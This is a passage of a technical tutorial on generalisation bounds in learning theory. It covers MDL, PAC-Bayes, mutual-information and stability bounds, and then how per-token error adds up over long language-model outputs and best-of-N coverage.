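*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* encodes the $k$th item of a list in $2\log_2k+1$ bits. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the limit on the gap is then 0.0136 for the first hypothesis, 0.0296 for the thousandth and 0.0396 for the millionth. The order of the list must not depend on the data.

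In 1991 Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover used code lengths to choose between probability models. Let $C(q)=\ln(1/\pi(q))$ be the code length of model $q$ in nats. A two-part code first names a model and then uses the model's probabilities to encode the answers, which takes $-\sum_i\ln q(Y_i|X_i)$ nats. One version of their estimator doubles the first part and picks the model $\hat q$ that minimises

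$$2C(q)-\sum_{i=1}^n\ln q(Y_i|X_i).$$

The guarantee follows from the argument for maximum likelihood. For each model, the square root of the likelihood ratio has mean $(1-H^2)^n$, so dividing it by this number gives a quantity with mean 1. The sum of these quantities over the list, weighted by $\pi$, has mean at most 1, and the term for $\hat q$ is no larger than the whole sum. Taking logarithms and using Jensen's inequality gives

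$$\mathbb E\Big[-n\ln(1-H^2(p,\hat q))\Big]\le\mathbb E\Big[C(\hat q)+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\frac{p(Y_i|X_i)}{\hat q(Y_i|X_i)}\Big].$$

The left side is at least $n\,\mathbb E\,H^2(p,\hat q)$. On the right, replacing $\hat q$ by any fixed model $q$ can only raise the value, because $\hat q$ is the minimiser. Hence

$$\mathbb E\,H^2(p,\hat q)\le\min_q\Big\{\frac{C(q)}{n}+\frac12\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\Big\}.$$

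If the truth is the thousandth model on an infinite list, the bound for 10,000 examples is 0.00145.

*Improved MDL Estimators Using Fiber Bundle of Local Exponential Families* (Miyamoto, Barron and Takeuchi, 2023) gives a more general theorem, which multiplies the code length by any $\alpha>1$ and bounds the Rényi divergence of order $1-1/\alpha$. For $\alpha=2$ this divergence is $-2\ln(1-H^2)$. The divergence approaches KL as $\alpha$ grows, but the code-length term grows without limit, so the theorem gives no useful bound on KL.

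According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), Barron and Cover required the sum of the prior weights to stay finite when each weight is raised to some power below 1. Doubling the code length satisfies this, because it squares the weights, and raising them to the power 1/2 recovers the original weights. Later work by Zhang and by Grünwald and Mehta weakened the requirement.

The code has to round real-valued parameters. A grid with spacing of order $1/\sqrt n$ is fine enough, so each parameter takes about $\frac12\ln n$ nats, or 6.6 bits for 10,000 examples. Peter Grünwald constructed such a code for exponential families, which include normal distributions and coin-flip models. For large $n$, it uses at most 0.73 nats per parameter more than the best possible code. Miyamoto and colleagues later obtained the same precision for other smooth families, such as mixtures of known densities,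 by adding slightly altered models to the list.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

In a continuous class, a single hypothesis usually has prior probability zero, and its code length is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s, let the learner spread its posterior over a region instead. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives them from an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan. For any function $g$ of the hypothesis and any posterior $\rho$,

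$$\mathbb E_{h\sim\rho}\,g(h)\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\mathbb E_{h\sim\pi}\,e^{g(h)}.$$

To prove it, we write the average of $e^{g}$ under $\pi$ as an average of $e^{g}\,\pi/\rho$ under $\rho$, then move the logarithm inside the average. Because the logarithm is concave, this step cannot increase the value, which gives the lower bound $\mathbb E_\rho\,g-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$. The inequality is a change of measure because it bounds an average under a data-dependent posterior by an average under a data-independent prior.

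Now set $g(h)=\lambda(L(h)-\hat L(h))$ for some fixed $\lambda>0$. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's argument shows that $e^{g(h)}$ has a mean of at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$ over training samples. This holds for each $h$, so it also holds after averaging over the prior. By Markov's inequality, $\mathbb E_\pi\,e^g$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Writing $L(\rho)$ and $\hat L(\rho)$ for the averages of the expected and training losses under $\rho$, we get

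$$L(\rho)\le\hat L(\rho)+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}\quad\text{for every }\rho.$$

If $\rho$ puts all its weight on one hypothesis $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/\pi(h))$, the same as the code length above. The best $\lambda$ depends on $\rho$ and therefore on the data, but the proof requires $\lambda$ to be chosen independently of the data. A learner can instead try a preset grid of values and divide $\delta$ among them, and this loosens the bound only slightly.

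A weight adds more to the divergence the more precisely the learner has to set it. If the prior for a weight is a bell curve of width 1 and the posterior has the same centre and width 0.1, the divergence is 1.8 nats. A width of 0.01 raises it to 4.1 nats, and an exact value makes it infinite. Keeping the width at 1 and moving the centre by 0.1 gives a divergence of only 0.005 nats. A million weights that each move this much add 5,000 nats, so a bound can be informative for a model with far more parameters than examples.

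For a given $\lambda$, the posterior with the smallest bound is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior by $e^{-\lambda\hat L(h)}$. With log loss and $\lambda=\eta n$, this is Bayes's rule with the likelihood raised to the power $\eta$, which Grünwald and van Ommen proposed as a remedy for misspecified models.

The guarantee applies to a predictor that draws a new hypothesis from $\rho$ for every case. If the loss is convex in the prediction, averaging the hypotheses' predictions under $\rho$ gives at most the same expected loss. A majority vote has at most twice the error rate of the random predictor, because the vote is wrong only when at least half of the hypotheses, weighted by $\rho$, are wrong.

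### Three forms and one worked case

Different choices of $g$ give different bounds. With $K=\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$, the three best-known forms are

$$\text{McAllester:}\quad L(\rho)\le\hat L(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}},$$

$$\text{Seeger–Maurer:}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat L(\rho)\,\big\|\,L(\rho)\big)\le\frac{K+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n},$$

$$\text{Catoni:}\quad L(\rho)\le\frac{1-\exp\big(-\frac{\lambda}{n}\hat L(\rho)-\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\big)}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}.$$

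*Generalization bounds* (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010) proves the first version by setting $g$ to $2(n-1)$ times the squared gap. The divergence on the left of the second is between two coin flips, whose probabilities of heads are the training error and the expected error. A computer can easily find the largest $L(\rho)$ that satisfies this second inequality.

Suppose the average training error is 0.02, the divergence is 5,000 nats, $n=60{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. McAllester's form limits the expected error to 0.224, and the Seeger–Maurer form limits it to 0.134. Catoni's form gives 0.155 with $\lambda=n$ and 0.134 with $\lambda=2n$.

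The difference comes from Pinsker's inequality, which is loose when one of the coins rarely lands heads. Applying it to the Seeger–Maurer form gives 0.224 again. The coin divergence accounts for the small variance of a low error rate, as Bernstein's inequality does. With no training errors, the Seeger–Maurer limit is 0.080 and McAllester's is 0.204. For a fixed divergence, the first shrinks like $1/n$ and the second like $1/\sqrt n$. Alquier reports that no other way of comparing the two error rates seems to give a smaller bound on average, apart from the small term $\ln(2\sqrt n)$.

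### Priors that use data

Using the data to choose the prior can bring it closer to the final posterior, which makes the bound much smaller. But the proof requires the prior to be independent of the sample used to compute $\hat L$. The prior may depend on the network's architecture, its random initial weights or other data sets. If it depends on the examples used to compute $\hat L$, the bound must include a penalty for that dependence.

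Splitting the data is the simplest solution. The learner builds the prior from the first part and computes the bound on the second. The posterior may still use all the data, but the training loss in the bound must come from the second part alone. In the worked case, suppose a prior built from 30,000 examples reduces the divergence to 500 nats. If the average error on the other 30,000 is again 0.02, the Seeger–Maurer limit falls from 0.134 to 0.057, although $n$ is half as large.

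A learner can also choose the prior from a preset menu. For 100 possible widths, the union bound adds $\ln100=4.6$ nats to the divergence. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved that the prior may even depend on the whole sample if the method of choosing it is differentially private. This means that replacing one example changes the probability of any set of priors by at most a factor $e^\eta$. Their theorem adds

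$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}+\eta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to the right-hand side of the Seeger–Maurer bound and replaces $2\sqrt n$ with $4\sqrt n$ in the logarithm. For $\eta=0.1$ in the worked case, the added terms come to 0.0056, while the divergence contributes 0.083.

Olivier Catoni used a prior proportional to $\pi(h)e^{-\beta L(h)}$, which favours hypotheses with low expected loss. Nobody can compute this prior, because it depends on the true distribution, but it is legitimate because it does not depend on the sample. Catoni then bounded the divergence from it by quantities that the learner can compute. The technique also removes a factor of $\ln n$ from some theoretical rates. Alquier shows that when the Bernstein condition holds with $\beta=1$ and constant $B$, the Gibbs posterior for a suitable $\lambda$ has expected excess risk, relative to the best hypothesis, of at most $12\,d\max\{2B,1\}/n$.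 The dimension $d$, like Watanabe's learning coefficient, measures how quickly the prior probability shrinks near the best hypothesis.

### Mutual information between data and output

Averaging over training samples gives a bound that does not require choosing a prior. Let $S$ be the training data and $W$ the hypothesis that the learner returns. For any fixed prior, the expected divergence from the posterior to the prior equals the mutual information $I(S;W)$ plus the divergence from the average posterior to the prior. The best prior is the average posterior, which makes the second term zero and leaves $I(S;W)$.

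Suppose that the loss of each hypothesis is $\sigma$-subgaussian, meaning that $\mathbb E\,e^{t(\ell-\mathbb E\ell)}\le e^{\sigma^2t^2/2}$ for every $t$. The PAC-Bayes argument without the Markov step gives

$$\mathbb E\,[L(W)-\hat L(W)]\le\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2n}+\frac{I(S;W)}{\lambda}.$$

The information is a fixed number, so we can choose the best $\lambda$. The same argument with the sign reversed covers negative gaps, and the result is the bound of Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*:

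$$\big|\mathbb E\,[L(W)-\hat L(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,I(S;W)}{n}}.$$

Losses between 0 and 1 have $\sigma=1/2$. A learner that ignores the data has $I(S;W)=0$ and no expected gap. For a learner that chooses among $N$ hypotheses, $I(S;W)$ is at most $\ln N$ nats, whatever the algorithm. For the 1,000 random guessers with 100 coin-flip labels, the bound is 0.186, and the typical gap was 0.16. Adding noise to the chosen hypothesis lowers $I(S;W)$ but usually raises the training loss.

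The bound on the average does not become a good bound with high probability. To keep the gap within $\pm\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, Xu and Raginsky's theorem asks for

$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac{I(S;W)}{\delta}+\ln\frac2\delta\Big).$$

With 1,000 hypotheses and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, this is about 113,000 examples if the information takes its largest value, $\ln1{,}000$. The union bound needs only 2,120.

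Mutual information also depends on the unknown data distribution, so a learner usually can't compute it from a sample. Perlaza and Zou (2024), in *The Generalization Error of Machine Learning Algorithms*, derive exact formulas for the expected gap instead of bounds. These contain mutual information, or the same divergence with its arguments reversed, plus a second term. The formulas also involve unknown distributions, so they are more useful for explaining the gap than for certifying its size.

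### When the information is infinite

Suppose the data are normal with variance 1 and the learner returns the sample mean. The output is an exact function of the data and can take any real value, so $I(S;W)$ is infinite. Yet no single example has much influence. In *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019), Yuheng Bu, Shaofeng Zou and Venugopal Veeravalli replaced the information about the whole sample with the information about one example at a time:

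$$\big|\mathbb E\,[L(W)-\hat L(W)]\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,I(Z_i;W)},\qquad Z_i=(X_i,Y_i).$$

For the sample mean, each term $I(Z_i;W)$ is about $1/(2n)$. With 10,000 examples and squared error capped at 1, the bound is 0.005. This is finite but about 125 times the true expected gap, which is about $0.4/n$, or 0.00004.

Between one example and the whole sample there are intermediate choices. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) uses random subsets of $m$ examples, and the bound of Xu and Raginsky is the case $m=n$. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, divide the data into $J$ blocks $S_1,\dots,S_J$ of $m$ examples. They compare a fixed prior with the distribution of the output given one block, averaged over the rest of the data:

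$$\mathbb E\,[L(W)-\hat L(W)]\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^J\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{W|S_j}\big\|\pi\big)}.$$

For the sample mean and a suitable prior, this gives a bound of $1/(2\sqrt{n-m})$. With $n = 10{,}000$ examples, the bound is 0.0050 for blocks of $m = 1$ example and 0.0071 for two blocks of $m = 5{,}000$. With a single block, the bound is infinite for every prior.

Frey and colleagues also prove that such bounds do not in general have a useful high-probability version. Their counterexample is a learner that usually returns a hypothesis with zero loss but overfits severely on rare samples. Averaging over the rest of the data hides the rare event, so the divergences stay small. A bound that grows only with $\ln(1/\delta)$ could then shrink no faster than about $1/\ln n$, even where the bound on the average shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

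### Conditional mutual information

In 2020, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou found another way to keep the information finite. They draw $n$ pairs of examples and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the learner's output gives about the coin tosses when all $2n$ examples are known. It is at most $n\ln2$.

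As in symmetrisation, the expected gap is the average difference in loss between the unused and the used member of a pair. For losses between 0 and 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1. Repeating the mutual-information argument with the coin tosses in place of the data gives

$$\big|\mathbb E\,[L(W)-\hat L(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

A learner might predict a return for every patient at least as old as the youngest returning patient in the training set. If age is a continuous measurement, the threshold is one patient's exact age, so $I(S;W)$ is infinite. But once we know the 20,000 ages in 10,000 pairs, the threshold can take at most 20,001 values, counting one for a sample with no returning patients. The CMI is then at most 9.9 nats, and the bound is 0.045. The same counting shows that the CMI is at most $k\ln(2n)$ nats for a compression scheme that keeps $k$ examples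 and no side information.

### Learners that reveal their data and still generalise

A learner's output can reveal its whole training set even when the gap between training loss and expected loss is small. Suppose each patient's record is one of a trillion equally likely codes, so codes almost never repeat. A hypothesis gives each code $j$ a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1, and the squares of the weights sum to at most 1. Its loss on code $j$ is $1-w_j$. The ERM learner gives weight $1/\sqrt n$ to each code in the training set and zero to the rest, so the nonzero weights show which codes it saw. With 10,000 examples, the training loss is 0.99 and the expected loss is almost exactly 1, so the gap is 0.01. The learner is also close to optimal, because no hypothesis has an expected loss below 0.999999.

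Yet the weights reveal which member of every pair was in the training set, so the CMI reaches its maximum of $n\ln2$ and the bound is $\sqrt{2\ln2}\approx1.18$ for every $n$. The bound grows with the amount the output reveals about the data, even when each revealed fact has little effect on the loss.

Mahdi Haghifam and colleagues proved in 2023 that this is a general problem for convex losses with bounded slope. Gradient descent on such losses can reach an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, the best possible rate, but they showed that no existing bound based on mutual information, CMI or PAC-Bayes can establish this rate. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights, a common device in such proofs, does not help. In 2024 Idan Attias and colleagues found that changing the algorithm can't solve the problem either. For this class of problems, any learner with excess risk $\varepsilon$ has a CMI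 of at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$ on some distribution. About $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough to reach that risk, so a learner that uses only that many has a CMI of order $n$, and the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

Ziqiao Wang and Yongyi Mao replied to Haghifam and colleagues in 2023 by adding a measure of how much the loss changes when one training example changes. In the example with codes, the two losses in a pair differ by only $1/\sqrt n$. Using this range instead of 1 multiplies the CMI bound by $1/\sqrt n$ and gives 0.012, close to the true gap of 0.01. In 2025 Milad Sefidgaran and colleagues obtained bounds of order $1/\sqrt n$ for several of the known counterexamples by measuring the information in a randomly projected and compressed copy of the weights and accounting separately for the change in loss that the compression causes.

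### Unbounded losses

The proofs use the boundedness of the loss only to limit the mean of $e^{g}$. Subgaussian losses, such as those with a bell-curve distribution, therefore satisfy nearly the same PAC-Bayes bound. For heavier tails, the cost rises steeply. If the losses have variance at most $v$ and nothing more is known, Alquier gives the bound

$$L(\rho)\le\hat L(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{v\,(1+\chi^2(\rho\|\pi))}{n\,\delta}}.$$

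The chi-squared divergence replaces KL here. When the learner picks one of 1,000 hypotheses with equal prior weights, $1+\chi^2$ is 1,000, whereas the KL divergence is 6.9. The bound also depends on the failure probability through $1/\delta$ instead of $\log(1/\delta)$. With $v=1$, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the limit on the gap is 1.41. Another approach cuts the loss off at some level and bounds the part above it separately, but this bound also shrinks more slowly with the number of examples when the tails are heavy.

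Smoothing with a weight of 1/10,000 caps the log loss on a yes-or-no answer at 9.9 nats. The bound on the gap grows in proportion to this range, so in the worked case McAllester's bound rises from 0.204 to 2.0 nats. This is vacuous, because giving each answer a probability of one half yields a log loss of only 0.69 nats.

Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, avoids the range altogether by aiming for Hellinger distance, as the theorem for maximum likelihood does. His inequality combines both uses of divergence. In the change of measure, set

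$$g(q)=-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\frac{p(Y_i|X_i)}{q(Y_i|X_i)}-n\ln(1-H^2(p,q)).$$

The mean of $e^{g(q)}$ over training samples is at most 1 for every model $q$, however large its losses can be. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{q\sim\rho}H^2(p,q)\le\frac1n\Big[\frac12\,\mathbb E_{q\sim\rho}\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\frac{p(Y_i|X_i)}{q(Y_i|X_i)}+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big].$$

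The posterior that minimises the right-hand side is proportional to the prior times the square root of the likelihood. Averaged over training samples, its squared Hellinger error is at most

$$\min_\rho\Big\{\frac12\,\mathbb E_{q\sim\rho}\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)}{n}\Big\},$$

where the minimum runs over distributions fixed before the data. If $\rho$ is a single model, this is the bound for the two-part code. For a class with a few parameters the rate is $\ln n/n$, and Zhang removes the logarithm with a more general choice of $g$.

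As with maximum likelihood, the guarantee carries over to KL if the ratio $p/q$ is bounded, but not in general.

### Stability

Algorithmic stability also depends on the algorithm instead of the class, but it directly measures how much each training example affects the loss. An algorithm has uniform stability $s$ if replacing one training example never changes the loss at any point by more than $s$. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced this definition in 2002.

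The bound on the expected gap takes one step. Let $\hat h^{(i)}$ be the hypothesis that the learner returns when a fresh example replaces $Z_i$. Then $Z_i$ is new to $\hat h^{(i)}$, and the loss of $\hat h^{(i)}$ on $Z_i$ has the same mean as the loss of $\hat h$ on new data. Writing $\ell(h,Z_i)$ for the loss of $h$ on example $i$,

$$\mathbb E\,[L(\hat h)-\hat L(\hat h)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\,\big[\ell(\hat h^{(i)},Z_i)-\ell(\hat h,Z_i)\big]\le s.$$

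In the example with a trillion codes, replacing one patient changes the loss at any code by at most $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound is 0.01, which equals the true gap. The proof does not require a bounded loss.

ERM is often unstable. Even with only two hypotheses and zero-one loss, changing one example can change which hypothesis ERM selects, and so change the loss at some points from 0 to 1. The generalisation gap is still small for such a class, so stability is sufficient but not necessary for a small gap.

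Adding a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the training loss makes many algorithms stable. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights $w$ and its slope is at most $G$. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards, so a weight vector at distance $r$ from the minimum has an objective value at least $\lambda r^2$ higher. Replacing one example changes the difference between two vectors' objective values by at most $2Gr/n$. The minimum can therefore move by at most $2G/(\lambda n)$, and the loss at any point by at most

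$$s=\frac{2G^2}{\lambda n}.$$

For logistic regression with input vectors of length at most 1, $G$ is 1. With $\lambda=0.01$ and 10,000 examples, the expected gap in log loss is at most 0.02 nats, however many inputs each record has. The expected excess risk over any fixed $w$ is at most $\lambda\|w\|^2+2/(\lambda n)$, where the first term arises because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. For the best $w$ of length up to 5, the $\lambda$ that minimises this bound gives 0.14. The progressive mixture's bound was smaller for ten inputs, at 0.0102, but it grows with the number of inputs.

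Gradient descent can be stable without a penalty. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer analysed the stochastic version, which uses one randomly chosen example at each step. They compared two runs whose training sets differ in one example. Each step has probability $1/n$ of using that example, and when it does, it moves the two weight vectors apart by at most $2G$ times the step size. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are not too long, steps on the shared examples never increase the distance. The expected generalisation gap is therefore at most $2G^2/n$ times the sum of the step sizes. For 10,000 steps of size 0.01 on 10,000 examples, with $G=1$, this bound is 0.02. With non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, steps on the shared examples can also move the two runs apart. Their guarantee then requires the step size to shrink in proportion to $1/t$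 at step $t$.

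## Error in long generated sequences

The bounds so far treat an answer as a single outcome. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and people usually report its error per token. A small error on each token can add up to a large error over a long answer.

### From tokens to whole answers

Given a prompt $x$, a next-token model $q$ assigns a probability to each possible first token, then to each possible second token given the first, and so on. The product of these numbers is the model's probability for a whole answer $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$:

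$$q(y|x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}q(y_t|x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. To generate an answer, a program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The log loss of the answer is the sum of the log losses of its tokens, so training on next tokens is maximum likelihood estimation for whole answers.

The KL divergence between whole answers also splits into a sum. The logarithm of $p(y|x)/q(y|x)$ is the sum of the log ratios of the tokens. Averaging term $t$ over $y_t$, with the earlier tokens fixed, gives the divergence between two next-token distributions. Averaging over the earlier tokens as well gives the chain rule:

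$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{y_{<t}\sim p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big).$$

The earlier tokens come from the true distribution, as they do in training data, and not from the model's own output.

Suppose every token is "yes" with probability 0.3, whatever came before, and the model always predicts 0.4. The KL is 0.0216 nats per token and 21.6 nats over 1,000 tokens, so the model's probability for a true answer is typically about 2.4 billion times too small. The squared Hellinger distance $H^2$ also grows with length, because $1-H^2$ for the whole answer is the product of the per-token values. Here that product is 0.004, so $H^2$ is 0.996, and one can almost always tell from a single answer which distribution it came from.

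The same total can arise in a less harmful way. If the model is perfect on 97.84 per cent of prompts and loses one nat per token on the rest, the KL is again 21.6, but $H^2$ is only 0.022. Sequence KL can therefore be the same for a model that is slightly wrong everywhere and one that is badly wrong on a few prompts.

### A lower bound that grows with length

Chen and colleagues show that sequence KL can grow with length even in a well-specified class with one parameter. For every proper estimator, they state, some truth in the class makes the KL at least

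$$\frac{T}{4n}$$

with probability at least 1/4, where $n$ is the number of training answers. With 10,000 answers this is 0.025 for 1,000 tokens and 2.5 for 100,000.

The construction extends the earlier example of a rare condition that the sample often misses. On a fraction $1/(2n)$ of prompts, the parameter sets the probability of heads for every token, and the class contains both a model that favours heads and its mirror image. On all other prompts, every model treats each token as a fair coin flip. If the sample has no rare prompt, the safest choice is to predict a fair coin, which still loses a fixed number of nats on every token of the answer to a rare prompt. In the published proof, the probability of heads ranges from 0.12 to 0.88 and the loss is 0.33 nats per token, which supports a bound of only about $T/(6n)$. Widening the range to 0.02 to 0.98 raises the loss to 0.60 nats per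 token and gives $T/(4n)$.

The bound applies only to proper estimators. An even mixture of the two extreme models over whole answers has a KL of at most $\ln2/(2n)$ from either of them, for every $T$. The first few tokens of a rare answer shift nearly all the mixture's weight to the correct model, so later tokens add almost nothing to the KL. Chen and colleagues analyse a more practical improper method, which takes a gradient step after each generated token and restores the original weights once the answer is complete. For models with fixed features and learned weights, their KL bound for this method does not depend explicitly on length.

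### Hellinger guarantees without a length factor

The earlier theorem for maximum likelihood holds for any kind of answer, including a long text. For a finite, well-specified class $\mathcal F$ of sequence models, it limits the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole answers to at most $\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n$. In the earlier example with 1,000 models and 10,000 training examples, the limit is 0.00099 whether the answers have ten tokens or ten thousand.

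*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* applies this bound to imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded decisions, such as the joint movements of a walking robot. Text generation is the special case in which each decision is a token. Older analyses started from the share $\varepsilon$ of decisions on which the learner differs from the expert. Up to a fraction $T\varepsilon$ of runs may contain a mistake, and one early mistake can ruin the rest of a run. If the total payoff of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the learner can lose up to $RT\varepsilon$ in average payoff. With a payoff of up to 1 per step, $R$ equals $T$ and this loss grows like $T^2$.

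For a deterministic expert, the Hellinger bound removes the extra factor of $T$. In text generation, such an expert has one answer $y^*$ to each prompt. At a prompt where the model gives it probability $q$, the squared Hellinger distance is $1-\sqrt q$, and the chance of deviating anywhere in the answer is

$$1-q=(1-\sqrt q)(1+\sqrt q)\le2H^2.$$

In the example, the model deviates from the expert at some point in at most 0.2 per cent of answers. The paper proves a similar result for environments that respond randomly to decisions, bounding the lost payoff by $8R\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n$. The learner and the expert share a history until the first deviation. The chance of deviating at some point is therefore the same on the expert's runs as on the learner's own, so errors do not compound.

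When the expert acts at random, the guarantee is weaker. If answers are scored between 0 and 1, the expected score falls by at most the total variation distance, which in the example is at most 0.045. A finer bound in the same paper has a main term of order $\sigma\sqrt{\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the part of the variance in payoff that comes from the expert's random choices. The paper also proves that the $1/\sqrt n$ rate is unavoidable in general, even for a learner that can query the expert during training.

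Length can still affect the bound through the size of the class. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, uses the same weights at every position, so a longer answer need not mean a larger class. If a learner instead chose one of 1,000 rules separately at each of 1,000 positions, $\ln|\mathcal F|$ would be 6,908 and the bound on $H^2$ would be 0.69.

The paper's experiments show both patterns. The researchers trained networks to imitate expert networks in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with payoffs scaled so that longer runs earned no more in total. The imitators' shortfall relative to the experts did not increase with the length of the run. It did increase with length in a third task, where the model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. The researchers link this increase to the complexity of the expert, roughly measured by the product of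 its weight matrices' norms, which also grew as the strings got longer.

### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

KL is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over true answers. Chen and colleagues study the whole distribution of this ratio. Their coverage profile is the share of true answers to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their true probability:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(q)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\ge N\right].$$

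Lower values are better. For the two models with a sequence KL of 21.6, the values are approximately:

| Error | $H^2$ | $N=10^3$ | $N=10^9$ | $N=10^{15}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, on every token | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Large, on 2.16% of prompts | 0.022 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Coverage matters for best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a program draws $N$ answers from the model and keeps the one that a checker, such as a set of software tests, scores highest. Suppose a correct answer has true probability 0.2 and the model assigns it probability 0.002. One draw has a 0.2 per cent chance of producing it, but 1,000 draws have an 86 per cent chance. If the model's probability were a billionth of the true one, 1,000 draws would almost never produce it.

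Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how far best-of-$N$ falls short of a source of good answers, in terms of the model's coverage of that source. For any such source and any scores between 0 and 1, if $\mathrm{Cov}_M\le1/2$, then best-of-$N$ with $N\ge2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ draws has an expected score at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\varepsilon$ below the source's. For $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, 922 draws are enough. Conversely, for every model and every $N\ge2$, there is a task on which best-of-$N$ falls short by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. The task rewards only answers that are at least $2N$ times as likely under the source as under the model. Each draw then succeeds with at most $1/(2N)$ of the source's probability of success, so $N$ draws succeed at most half as often as the source.

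The source can differ from the training data. For example, if a tenth of the training answers are correct, the source can be only the correct ones. This multiplies the share of poorly covered answers by at most ten and the threshold $N$ by ten.

A bound on KL gives a bound on coverage, but a weak one:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(q)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}{\ln N-1+1/N}.$$

With a KL of 21.6, guaranteeing a value of at most 0.1 this way requires $N$ to be about $10^{94}$. Hellinger distance gives a much tighter bound, $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le2N H^2/(\sqrt N-1)^2$. In the earlier example with $H^2\le0.00099$, this bound is 0.0021 for $N=1{,}000$ and doesn't depend on sequence length. However, it never falls below $2H^2$, no matter how many draws one takes.

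### Why maximum likelihood gives good coverage

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues adds an improvement with $N$. Let $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ be the same covering number as in the Hellinger bound for infinite classes, now applied to the log probabilities of whole answers. If the class is well-specified and $N\ge8$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the MLE satisfies, up to a constant factor,

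$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat q)\lesssim\underbrace{\frac1{\ln N}\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\Big\{\frac{\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\Big\}}_{\text{fine}}+\underbrace{\frac{\ln\mathcal N(c\ln N)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}_{\text{coarse}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The expression in braces is the Hellinger bound for the MLE, and the fine term divides it by $\ln N$. The coarse term uses a much cruder cover, which can treat two models as the same when their probabilities differ by up to a factor $N^c$.

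The proof counts the training answers whose probability a model badly underestimates. If a model has poor coverage, the sample will contain many such answers, and a crude cover is enough to show this for all models at once. Each of these answers lowers the model's log-likelihood by about $\ln N$ relative to the truth. The model could offset this loss by fitting the other answers better than the truth does, but the square-root argument for maximum likelihood limits the total gain to about $n$ times the expression in braces. The MLE's likelihood is at least that of the truth, so the MLE can badly underestimate only a few answers. As in the Hellinger proof, the argument does not depend on how large the ratios can be.

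The coarse term accounts for outcomes that never appear in the sample. If no patient in the sample has the complication that affects one in a thousand, the KL of the MLE is infinite, but $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is only 0.001 for every $N$. Chen and colleagues construct a class with $d$ outcomes, all but one rare, in which the MLE misses a total probability of order $d/n$ until $N$ is very large. Another construction shows that the fine term is also necessary for the MLE.

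For a model with ten weights, fixed features of length at most 1, and answers of 1,000 tokens, $\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ is about $10\ln(1{,}000/\varepsilon)$. With 10,000 training answers and $\delta=0.05$, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is 0.0076 at $N=1{,}000$ and 0.0058 at $N=1{,}000{,}000$, so extra draws help little here. Making the answers ten times as long raises the bound at $N=1{,}000$ only to 0.0102, but it raises the lower bound on KL for proper estimators tenfold.

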